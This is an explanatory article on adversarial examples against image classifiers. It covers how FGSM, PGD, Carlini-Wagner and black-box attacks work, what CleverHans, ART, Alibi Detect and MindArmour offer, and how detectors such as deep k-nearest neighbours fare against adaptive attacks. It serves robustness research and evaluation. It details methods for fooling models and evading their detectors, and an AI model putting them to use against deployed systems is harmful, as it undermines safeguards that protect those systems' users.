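# Detecting adversarial attacks on deployed models: what CleverHans and similar libraries offer, and how well inference-time defences hold

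## Adversarial examples and the methods that produce them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, labels the original a panda. After the attacker changes the pixels by an amount too small to see, the same classifier labels the picture a gibbon.

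A defender can either make the model harder to fool or add a detector, a separate component that flags suspicious inputs so that the system can refuse them. CleverHans, one of the oldest software libraries in this area, supplies standard implementations of attacks, and a few other libraries also include detectors. A detector's reliability depends on what the attacks can do, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers have studied the question longest.

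The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Battista Biggio and others had published similar attacks a little earlier that year. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the phrase and now prefers a wider definition, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the change. A photograph of an apple in a mesh bag counts if someone took it to confuse the model. The narrower sense, a small change to a natural input, is still used in theoretical work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), and is the one that matters for most detectors.

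An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs a targeted attack, because the lock opens only if the model identifies them as an authorised user.

### Distances and budgets

"Small" needs a measure. A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures of ten kinds of object, 32 pixels square, and ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes. If δ is the list of changes that the attacker makes, three distances are in common use:

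- L0 counts the pixels that changed at all.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value.

L0, L2 and L∞ distances can rank the same two changes very differently. Turning one black MNIST pixel white gives a distance of 1 under all three. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L∞ distance of 0.1.

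The perturbation budget, written ε, is the maximum distance allowed between the original image and the altered one. It is there partly so that nobody has to relabel altered images, since a small enough change leaves the correct label the same. Too large a budget makes the test meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square. Goodfellow calls this set-up a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, but a poor model of most real attacks, where the attacker need not stay close to a clean image.

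### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier shows the mechanism with nothing hidden. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and decides between two classes according to whether the total, the score, is above or below zero. Suppose that it reads 784 pixels and that every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way, by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and together they move it by

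784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92.

If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, moving the score from −1.96 to +1.96 raises the probability of the second class from about 12% to about 88%, even though no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided the sign of each change, the score would typically move by about 0.14.

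Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, generalised this argument. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score can change by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs while the L∞ distance stays at ε. They tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

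It is less settled whether the same account explains deep neural networks, which stack many layers with non-linear steps between them. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that such networks behave almost linearly in practice. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear case is best read as proof that high dimension alone is enough to cause the problem. The attack that Goodfellow's team derived from it works on deep networks whether or not the linear account explains them.

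### Three attacks

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest one. The logits for an input x are written Z(x). The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. During training, a loss function J measures how badly the output fits the correct label y, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss. The attacks below instead hold the parameters fixed and adjust the image.

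**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)** takes a single step. The attacker feeds in the image x, computes the loss for the correct label, and works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives for each pixel the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel rose. From this list of numbers the attacker keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss:

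x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Finally, the attacker clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1. For a targeted version, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step. At ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) omits the sign function and prints the formula as x + ε · ∇ₓJ. That is a different attack, the fast gradient value method, which does not limit each pixel's change to ε. In the linear example, with the score as the quantity to raise, each gradient entry has size 0.05, so the unsigned formula with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel by 0.005 and raises the score by about 0.2, compared with 3.92 with the sign. On a model with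 steep gradients, the unsigned formula instead changes pixels by more than ε.

**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** repeats the step. FGSM trusts the gradient at the original image for the whole distance ε, and in a deep network the gradient may have turned long before then. PGD takes shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget. Under an L∞ limit, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attacker starts from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the attack from several such points, keeping the most damaging result. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they used ε = 8 and steps of 2.

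They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence comes from experiments on two small datasets, and it does not rule out rare points with higher loss that gradient steps fail to reach. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for defences.

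Developers also use the same attack in adversarial training. They attack the model throughout training and train it to label the altered images correctly, so that it minimises the loss under the worst change the attack can find. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

That network scored 56.1% against FGSM, so testing it with this one-step method alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by ten percentage points.

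**The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack** poses the problem the other way round. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and do as much damage as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the outcome, a chosen target class t, and look for the smallest change that achieves it. They minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where the first term is the squared L2 distance from the original and the second penalises failure to reach the target:

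f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner part compares the target's logit with that of its strongest rival. If the rival's logit is 7 and the target's is 4, f is 3, and the search keeps changing the image to lower it. With the confidence constant κ set to 0, f stops falling once the two logits are equal, and the search then works only on making the change smaller. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 20, at which point softmax makes the target nearly 500 million times as probable as its strongest rival. A higher κ therefore produces an image that the model misclassifies with more confidence, but it requires a larger change.

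The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never changes; if it is too large, the search reaches the target class but alters the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner choose c by binary search. They run the whole minimisation for each value, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keep the adversarial image closest to the original. To keep pixels within the valid range, they write x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w. The method is slow compared with FGSM, which takes one gradient step. In their comparison of loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of the binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

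Using logits in f instead of probabilities matters a great deal, because softmax flattens out when a model is confident. For one loss built on probabilities, the average gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial one, so no single value of c suited the whole path. Defensive distillation, a defence of the time, in effect exploited this flatness. It trained networks whose logits were roughly a hundred times larger than usual, so the gradients of the probabilities rounded to zero and the success rate of earlier attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. The logit-based attack succeeded on every image. The adversarial examples still existed, and the defence had only hidden the gradients leading to them, an effect known as gradient masking.

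### Attacks without access to the model

All three attacks need gradients, so they assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Authors use "black-box" loosely, and it matters a good deal whether the outputs include probabilities or only a label.

One black-box method is to estimate the gradient. The attacker changes one pixel value by a small amount h, measures how much the loss changes, and divides by h. Repeating this for every pixel value estimates the whole gradient, but Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) report in *Prior Convictions* that this takes 268,204 queries per gradient for Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. They also showed that an attacker can succeed with only part of the gradient. With the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values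 and random signs for the rest, a single FGSM step at ε = 0.05 fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

Methods that need fewer queries probe in random directions, changing all the pixels at once. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) make two copies of the image, add a random pattern to one, subtract it from the other, and compare the model's outputs. They repeat this with many patterns, weight each pattern by the difference in outputs, and average the results to get a rough gradient, which they feed into PGD. Their targeted attack on Inception v3 succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. At the price they quote for one commercial image-recognition service, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, that comes to about $28 an image. When the model returned only its top label, the attack still worked 90%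 of the time, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

The other route is a transfer attack, which needs no queries. The attacker builds adversarial examples on their own model and sends them to the target. Szegedy and colleagues noticed early on that this could work, even between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. The rates in their first experiments were modest and uneven. In one case, a network misclassified 20.3% of the images made to fool a slightly larger one, but made no errors on images with larger random noise. Later methods raised the rates. Goodfellow reports an experiment by Liu and others in which images built to fool four ImageNet networks together reduced the accuracy of a fifth, not used to build them, to between 0% and 6%. Raising κ also helps. Carlini and Wagner saw transfer approach 100% at κ of about 20 between two MNIST models trained on different data.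 Targeted attacks transfer less reliably than untargeted ones.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained models share mistakes because of patterns in the data. In their account, images contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that people do not notice. Any model trained for accuracy will pick up these patterns, and a small change to an image can reverse them. To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, but a fresh model trained on it did well on the original, unaltered test images, so the small changes must have carried real information about the classes. They allow that other kinds of adversarial example exist, and cite a construction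 that does not use such patterns. Because separately trained models share mistakes, keeping a model's parameters secret gives a defender limited protection.

### Flagging an input and classifying it

A detector gives each input a score, higher for more suspicious inputs, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much alone; a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that two detectors tested on CIFAR-10 could catch 70% of attacks only at a false positive rate of 40%.

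A robust model, meaning one that resists adversarial examples by itself, must classify the altered input correctly, so it still has to label the doctored panda "panda". A detector only has to detect that something is wrong with the image and reject it, without identifying what it shows. This seemed easier, which drew researchers to detection after early attempts at robust classification had mostly failed. Adding a detector to a classifier also gives the attacker a second condition to meet, because the altered image must score below the detector's threshold as well as produce the wrong label.

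## What CleverHans and similar libraries contain

CleverHans is mainly a set of attacks that researchers run against their own models to measure how well the models resist them. It has a reputation as a tool for detecting adversarial attacks, but nothing in it monitors a model in use. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it, much as a model can score well on test data without learning the intended task.

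### The attacks in CleverHans

In their report on version 2.1.0, Papernot and colleagues list eleven attacks. Three of them are FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. The other eight are:

- **L-BFGS**, the attack from Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper, which uses a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen label.
- **The basic iterative method**, which repeats the FGSM step as PGD does, but starts from the original image and not from random points around it.
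- **The momentum iterative method**, which adds a running total of earlier gradients to each step. A version aimed at several models at once won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS conference.
- **The elastic net method**, which is the Carlini-Wagner attack with an extra penalty on the sum of the absolute changes. The penalty sets many small pixel changes to exactly zero.
- **The Jacobian-based saliency map approach**, which alters a few pixels a lot. At each step it picks the pair that does most to raise the target class's output and lower the others.
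- **DeepFool**, which treats the network as linear near the image and steps towards the closest boundary between classes. It works only as an untargeted attack.
- **Feature adversaries**, which make the network's internal representation of one image resemble its representation of another.
- **SPSA**, which estimates the gradient by probing in random directions, and so can attack a model whose gradients are missing or useless.

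The only defence in version 2.1.0 is adversarial training, which averages the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones. Papernot and colleagues were wrong to say in 2018 that every defence proposed until then changed how a model learns. Carlini, one of their co-authors, had tested a series of detectors with Wagner the year before.

Papernot and colleagues argue for a shared library of attacks. If a research group reports that its model keeps 90% accuracy under attack, the model may be robust, or the group may have written a weak version of the attack. When everyone uses the same code, two scores at least measure the same thing. Papernot and colleagues therefore ask users to report the library version, the attack and all its settings, and they raise the first part of the version number whenever a bug fix would change a benchmark result.

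The CleverHans report goes too far in adding that a high score obtained with the library assures a researcher that the model is robust. In release notes collected by Safety CLI, a database of Python packages, the developers said that many attacks had become stronger in version 3 and warned users not to compare results from versions 2 and 3. Some of the good scores from version 2 may therefore have reflected weak attacks, a problem the library was meant to solve. A follow-up release fixed a bug in how PGD handled its budget, ε. The report's example sentence for presenting a result also uses only FGSM, a one-step attack that can make a model look more robust than it is.

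### Version 4 and its upkeep

The current release of CleverHans, 4.0.0, dates from 24 July 2021, according to Snyk, a service that checks software packages for security problems. It runs on JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2, which are frameworks for building and training neural networks. Attacks and defences are in separate folders, and the defences folder has separate scripts for each framework. The maintainers, a laboratory at the University of Toronto, say the library focuses on reference implementations of attacks.

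The developers also describe CleverHans as under continual development, which is no longer true. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, counted no commits (recorded changes to the code) in the year before its 2025 check. The repository was last updated on 10 April 2024, and in May 2026 the tracker SourcePulse's *cleverhans by cleverhans-lab* still listed the last commit as two years old. The developers list their test set-up as Python 3.6 with PyTorch 1.7 and TensorFlow 2.4, all several years out of date. The attacks have not changed, so the code remains useful for reproducing older results, but it will probably need some repairs to work with current frameworks.

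### Deep k-nearest neighbours

The closest thing to a detector in the CleverHans repository is a script for deep k-nearest neighbours, a method from Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). An ordinary k-nearest-neighbours classifier finds the k training examples most similar to an input and takes a majority vote of their labels. The deep version does this at every layer of a trained neural network.

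Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation, and images that the layer treats alike have similar lists. Suppose that an attacker has altered a handwritten 6 so that the network reads it as a 5. In the first layer, the altered image still lies among other 6s, because its pixels have barely changed. By the last layer, it lies among the 5s. A clean 6 usually has 6s for neighbours all the way through. The method measures this disagreement between layers in four steps:

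1. Run the image through the network and record its representation at each layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training images with the closest representations. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75.
3. For each possible label j, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label. This count is the nonconformity, α(x, j).
4. Compare the count with those of a calibration set, labelled images that played no part in training. The share of calibration images whose own count is at least as high is p_j(x).

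The method predicts the label with the highest p_j(x) and uses that value as the prediction's credibility. Low credibility means that few images with known labels had as little support from their neighbours as x does.

For example, a network with four layers gives each image 4 × 75 = 300 neighbours, and the calibration set might contain 750 images. If a clean 6 has 290 neighbours labelled 6, its nonconformity for that label is 10. If 600 calibration images have a nonconformity of 10 or more, the credibility is 600/750 = 0.8. Suppose the attacked version has 180 neighbours labelled 5, 110 labelled 6 and 10 with other labels. Its nonconformity is 120 for the label 5 and 190 for the label 6. If only 15 calibration images reach 120 and 3 reach 190, the method predicts a 5 with a credibility of 15/750 = 0.02. A detector that rejects images with a credibility below 0.1 accepts the clean image and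 rejects the attacked one.

The calibration set also limits the false positive rate, but not the rate of missed attacks. With a threshold of 0.1, the detector should reject at most about one clean image in ten, if the clean images in deployment resemble those in the calibration set.

In Papernot and McDaniel's tests on MNIST, the method hardly affected accuracy on clean images, which was 99.1% compared with 99.2% for the network alone. Under attack, it recovered some of the correct labels:

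| Attack on MNIST | Network alone | With deep k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 0.7% | 94.4% |

Most of the remaining errors had low credibility. The 94.4% comes from an attack that was easy to undo, because with κ = 0 the Carlini-Wagner attack moves the image only just far enough to fool the last layer. All three attacks also targeted the bare network, and the attacker did not know about the neighbour check.

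Papernot and McDaniel tried an attack designed for their method, a feature adversary that pushes the image's first-layer representation towards that of one training image from another class. It had little success. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) describes a more effective attack. Gradient masking is built into the method, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the same 75 neighbours in place. The vote count then stays the same, so an attacker using gradient descent has no useful gradient.

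Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the vote with a smooth approximation. The real method counts a training image as a neighbour only if it lies within a certain distance, whereas in the approximation its contribution changes gradually around that distance. They then used gradient descent to pull the attacked image towards 75 training images of a wrong class, at all layers at once. The attack needs enough neighbours with the wrong label, but not a close match with any one of them.

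At an L∞ budget of 0.2 on MNIST, the older attack left the classifier with 88.9% accuracy. The new attack reduced it to 17.4%, and to zero at a budget of 0.3. The credibility score caught many of these images. But although the new attack was not designed to raise credibility, a threshold of 0.1 still missed 28% of the successful attacks at the smaller budget and 43% at the larger. The threshold also lowered accuracy on clean digits from 98.8% to 91.2%, a poor result for MNIST.

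In a second paper, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), Sitawarin and Wagner improved the attack by updating the list of nearby training images during the search. They measured the average L2 change needed to fool each model, so a higher figure means a more robust model. The figure was 1.40 for the plain network, 1.75 for deep k-nearest neighbours and 2.83 for a network with adversarial training. Adding the neighbour search to the adversarially trained network gave 2.46. The comparison is not exact, since they used the Carlini-Wagner attack for the networks without the neighbour search, but it gives no sign that the search makes an adversarially trained network more robust.

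The same paper has the best evidence in favour of the credibility score. When Sitawarin and Wagner required their attack to reach a credibility of at least 0.275, the average change rose to 3.39, and at the maximum credibility of 1 it rose to 4.03. These changes were plainly visible and made the digit look partly like the target class. They concluded that the score might be useful for filtering L2 attacks on MNIST, but acknowledged that a better attack could prove them wrong. A threshold of 0.275 would also reject more clean digits than the threshold of 0.1, which already rejected many.

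They also had to correct their results for a defence based on neighbours, which they proposed in 2019 and which had seemed to beat adversarial training by a wide margin. They now mark its code on GitHub as deprecated and its results as inaccurate, because their stronger attack succeeded with smaller changes than they had reported.

Results on colour images follow the same pattern. In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked a neighbour-based classifier built on a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. Their attack reduced its accuracy to 35.1%, compared with 60.7% and 58.9% under two earlier attacks, including Sitawarin and Wagner's first. The attack also worked when the attacker did not know exactly which layers the defender searched. Targeting two blocks of layers when the defender used only one of them reduced the attack's effect by at most a few percentage points. The researchers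 measured only accuracy, so the credibility score remains untested on these images.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, began at IBM and covers much more. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes 18 attacks, including several that need no gradients, and functions that clean an input before prediction. The library also works with models other than neural networks, such as decision trees. Some of its detectors look for poisoned training data, a different problem in which the attacker tampers with the examples the model learns from.

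Three detectors are designed to detect adversarial examples. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.evasion* documentation, each takes a batch of inputs and returns a yes-or-no verdict for every input, with a report of the details behind it. They differ mainly in what the developer has to supply.

**The binary input detector** is a second classifier that learns to separate clean inputs from adversarial ones. The developer chooses its architecture and provides a training set with clean inputs labelled 0 and adversarial inputs labelled 1. ART can generate the adversarial inputs, but the developer must choose the attack and its strength.

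**The binary activation detector** works the same way, but learns from the activations of one of the protected model's layers (the numbers that layer produces) instead of from the pixels. The developer also has to choose the layer.

**The subset-scanning detector** needs no training and no adversarial examples. The developer supplies ordinary inputs as background data and names a layer. The documentation credits a 2013 anomaly-detection method by McFowland, Speakman and Neill. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page on PyPI instead credits a 2018 paper by Speakman and others, who adapted the method to neural networks.

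The scan looks for a group of units in the layer that are unusually active together, even if no single one stands out. For each unit, it first works out a p-value, the share of background inputs that activated the unit at least as strongly as the new input does. On ordinary inputs, these p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The scan then picks a cut-off, a, and counts the units with p-values at or below it. Under the default scoring rule, named after Berk and Jones, a group of n such units scores

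n × ln(1/a).

The scan tries many cut-offs and keeps the highest score. In a layer with 1,000 units, an ordinary input would have about 50 units at or below 0.05, for a score of 50 × ln 20 ≈ 150. Its highest score would be about 368, at a cut-off of roughly 0.37. If an attack pushes 150 units to 0.05 or below, the score at the 0.05 cut-off is about 449, which already exceeds the ordinary input's highest score. Units in a real network tend to rise and fall together, so ordinary scores vary more than in this calculation, and the developer has to check the method on clean data. ART has a function for this that scores a clean set and an adversarial set and reports how well the scores separate them.

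### Alibi Detect

Alibi Detect comes from Seldon, a company that sells software for running models in production. It is mainly meant to detect when incoming data no longer resembles the training data. Ecosyste.ms' *alibi-detect* page lists thirteen detectors for gradual change in the data, ten for outliers and two for adversarial examples.

One of these two uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Developers normally train an autoencoder to make the rebuilt image look like the original. Giovanni Vacanti and Arnaud Van Looveren, who published this method in 2020, instead train it so that the protected classifier gives the same answer for both. If M(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities for the image x, and A(x) is the rebuilt image, the loss is

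D( M(x) ‖ M(A(x)) ),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To calculate it for two lists of probabilities, p and q, multiply each pᵢ by ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) and add up the results. It is zero when the lists are identical. Training uses only clean images and leaves the classifier unchanged.

In use, the detector takes the same quantity as its score. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a clean panda a 95% probability of being a panda, and gives the rebuilt image 90%. The score is about 0.02. Suppose it then gives an attacked panda a 90% probability of being a gibbon, but rebuilding the image removes the effect of the attack and lowers that probability to 10%. The score is now 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. The detector flags only the attacked image if its threshold lies between the two scores. The system can also replace the classifier's original answer with its answer for the rebuilt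 image.

The method assumes that rebuilding the image removes the attack. That is plausible if the attacker knows only the classifier. An attacker who also has the autoencoder can compute gradients through both networks and look for an image that fools the classifier before and after rebuilding, which would keep the score low.

The other detector trains a second model to copy the classifier's outputs and flags inputs on which the two disagree. It works on text and time series as well as images. It misses adversarial examples that transfer between the models, because both then give the same wrong output.

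Alibi Detect has no general set of attacks, but it offers ready-made adversarial CIFAR-10 images for testing. Its current version uses the Business Source License 1.1, whose standard terms permit copying and testing but not production use, unless the owner grants further rights. Older versions were open source.

### MindArmour and Foolbox

MindArmour is the security library for MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, and has the widest choice of detectors. MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors* documentation lists six:

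- The error-based detector rebuilds the input with an autoencoder and rejects it if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.
- The divergence-based detector also uses an autoencoder, but compares the protected model's outputs for the two versions, much as Alibi Detect does.
- The region-based detector samples points around the input, ten by default, and checks whether the model's prediction for the region matches its prediction for the input itself. Fitting it means searching for the largest region that does not reduce accuracy on clean, labelled data.
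- The spatial-smoothing detector compares the input with a slightly blurred copy.
- The similarity detector looks for queries that closely resemble earlier ones, a sign that someone may be running a black-box attack.
- The ensemble detector combines the verdicts of other detectors, by vote unless the developer chooses otherwise.

None of them needs adversarial examples for fitting. Like CleverHans, Foolbox, another widely used Python library, supplies attacks but no detectors. Its attacks work on PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX models.

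| Library | Attacks | Detectors for adversarial examples | Frameworks | Licence | Latest release or activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 11 in version 2.1.0 | None ready for use; one related script | JAX, PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 | MIT | 4.0.0, July 2021; last update April 2024 |
| ART | 18 in version 1.0.0 | 3 | TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and others | MIT | Repository updated December 2025 |
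| Alibi Detect | None; ready-made adversarial images | 2 | TensorFlow; PyTorch for some other detectors | Business Source License 1.1 | 0.12.0, April 2024 |
| MindArmour | Yes, in a separate module | 6, one of which combines others | MindSpore | Apache 2.0 | Documentation for version 1.6 |

The date for ART comes from OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code. In June 2026, the site listed ART's last update as 180 days earlier. Of the libraries in the table, ART is the natural starting point for a new project that needs both attacks and detectors.

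### What the default settings establish

A detector's default settings mostly control how it treats clean inputs. MindArmour's error-based detector defaults to a false positive rate of 1%, and its spatial-smoothing detector to 5%. The software then finds a threshold that produces this rate on clean data supplied by the developer. If later inputs resemble that data, the developer knows roughly what share of clean inputs the detector will wrongly flag. The setting does not indicate how many attacks the detector will catch. MindArmour's code examples do not indicate this either, because their "adversarial" inputs are arrays of random numbers that only demonstrate how to call the functions.

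ART's two binary detectors learn from attacks, but only those the developer chose. A high detection rate on FGSM images with ε = 0.1 may or may not carry over to other attacks, so the developer has to test those separately.

If a standard library attack with default settings fools a model within the budget, the model is vulnerable, but if the attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be unsuitable. Deep k-nearest neighbours was 88.9% accurate under a feature adversary, a type of attack included in CleverHans, but only 17.4% accurate under an attack designed specifically for it with the same budget. Standard test suites such as AutoAttack, and the RobustBench leaderboard built around it, make poorly chosen settings less likely when testing an ordinary classifier, but they do not account for an added detector.

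ART has a wrapper that joins a classifier and a detector into a single model with one extra class, "adversarial". The library's attacks can then use gradients from both to search for an image that gets the wrong label without triggering the detector. The wrapper works only if the detector has usable gradients, and a detector that withstands these attacks may still fail against others. Even so, this test is far more informative than running the same attack against the classifier alone and counting how many of the resulting images the detector flags.

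## What detectors measure

Every detector computes some quantity from the input or from the network's response to it, on the assumption that this quantity usually differs between adversarial examples and ordinary inputs. Researchers have proposed several such quantities, and each misses different attacks.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested directly whether adversarial inputs follow a different distribution from the training data. They compared batches of inputs with the training data using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is small when two samples come from the same distribution and grows as the distributions diverge. The discrepancy was 0.105 for clean MNIST digits and 0.603 for FGSM images at ε = 0.275. In all 200 trials with batches of 50 FGSM images, a formal test rejected the hypothesis that the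 batch and the training data came from the same distribution. Detecting the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which alters only a few pixels, required a batch of 100.

The test has little use as a defence. It tests a whole batch and cannot identify the attacked inputs, and it became less reliable when the researchers mixed in clean images. It also responds to any departure from the training data, whether or not it is an attack. Blurring the digits raised the statistic to 1.021, well above the FGSM figure. An attack on decision trees that changes about one pixel left the statistic at 0.1, and the test failed to detect this attack even in batches of 500.

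Practical detectors score each input separately. Most papers summarise the scores by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. An AUC well below 50% means attacks usually score lower than ordinary inputs, the opposite of what the designer intended.

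### A classifier trained on attacks

The most direct approach is to train a classifier on clean and attacked inputs and let it learn which traces distinguish them. ART's two binary detectors also do this. Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class for attacked digits to an MNIST classifier. They attacked an ordinary network, then trained a new one on batches of two-thirds clean digits and one-third attacked ones. The new network assigned the extra class to more than 99.7% of FGSM images with ε of 0.2 or above and to 83.8% of saliency map images. It also assigned that class to 0.5% of clean digits, and its accuracy on clean digits was between 98.0% and 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the original.

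The results were much worse when the test attack differed from the training attack. A network trained only on FGSM images detected 9.6% of saliency map images and misclassified nearly all the rest. A network trained on saliency map images did better on FGSM images, detecting between 77% and 99.6% of them, depending on ε. On DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, the extra class did not stop the saliency map attack at all, though the attacker had to change about 5.8 features of an app instead of 2.3.

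In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues attached a small second network to one of a classifier's inner layers and left the classifier unchanged. The second network uses that layer's activations to estimate the probability that the input is adversarial. They trained it on CIFAR-10 images, each paired with an attacked version, and measured its accuracy on an equal mix of the two, where guessing would score 50%. It scored above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that cut it below 10%.

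On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the detector's accuracy was at least 85%, except when it was trained on an L2 version of the basic iterative method with the smallest budget, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget recognised the small-budget images with 78% accuracy, so those images did contain a trace of the attack that the first detector had failed to learn.

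Detectors trained on large adversarial changes mostly do badly on small ones. Metzen and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports the same weakness in a similar detector by Gong and others, which classifies the images themselves rather than a layer's activations. A defender who does not know the attacker's budget would do better to train on small changes, or on a range of sizes.

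Clean data can also differ from what the detector saw in training. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector trained on simulated particle-physics events and tested on real ones. At high decision thresholds, it accepted only about 80% of clean events, and it labelled some real, unaltered events as adversarial.

### Density and disagreement

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) looked for measurements that should identify any unnatural input, whichever attack produced it. They started from the common view that the tiny share of possible pixel combinations that look like photographs or digits lie on or near a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold. An attack changes an image in ways that do not occur naturally, so it should push the image off this surface.

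**Kernel density** measures how crowded the neighbourhood of an input is. Let φ(x) be the activations of the network's last hidden layer for the input x, and let x₁ to x_N be the training images of the class that the network predicts for x. The density is

K(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ).

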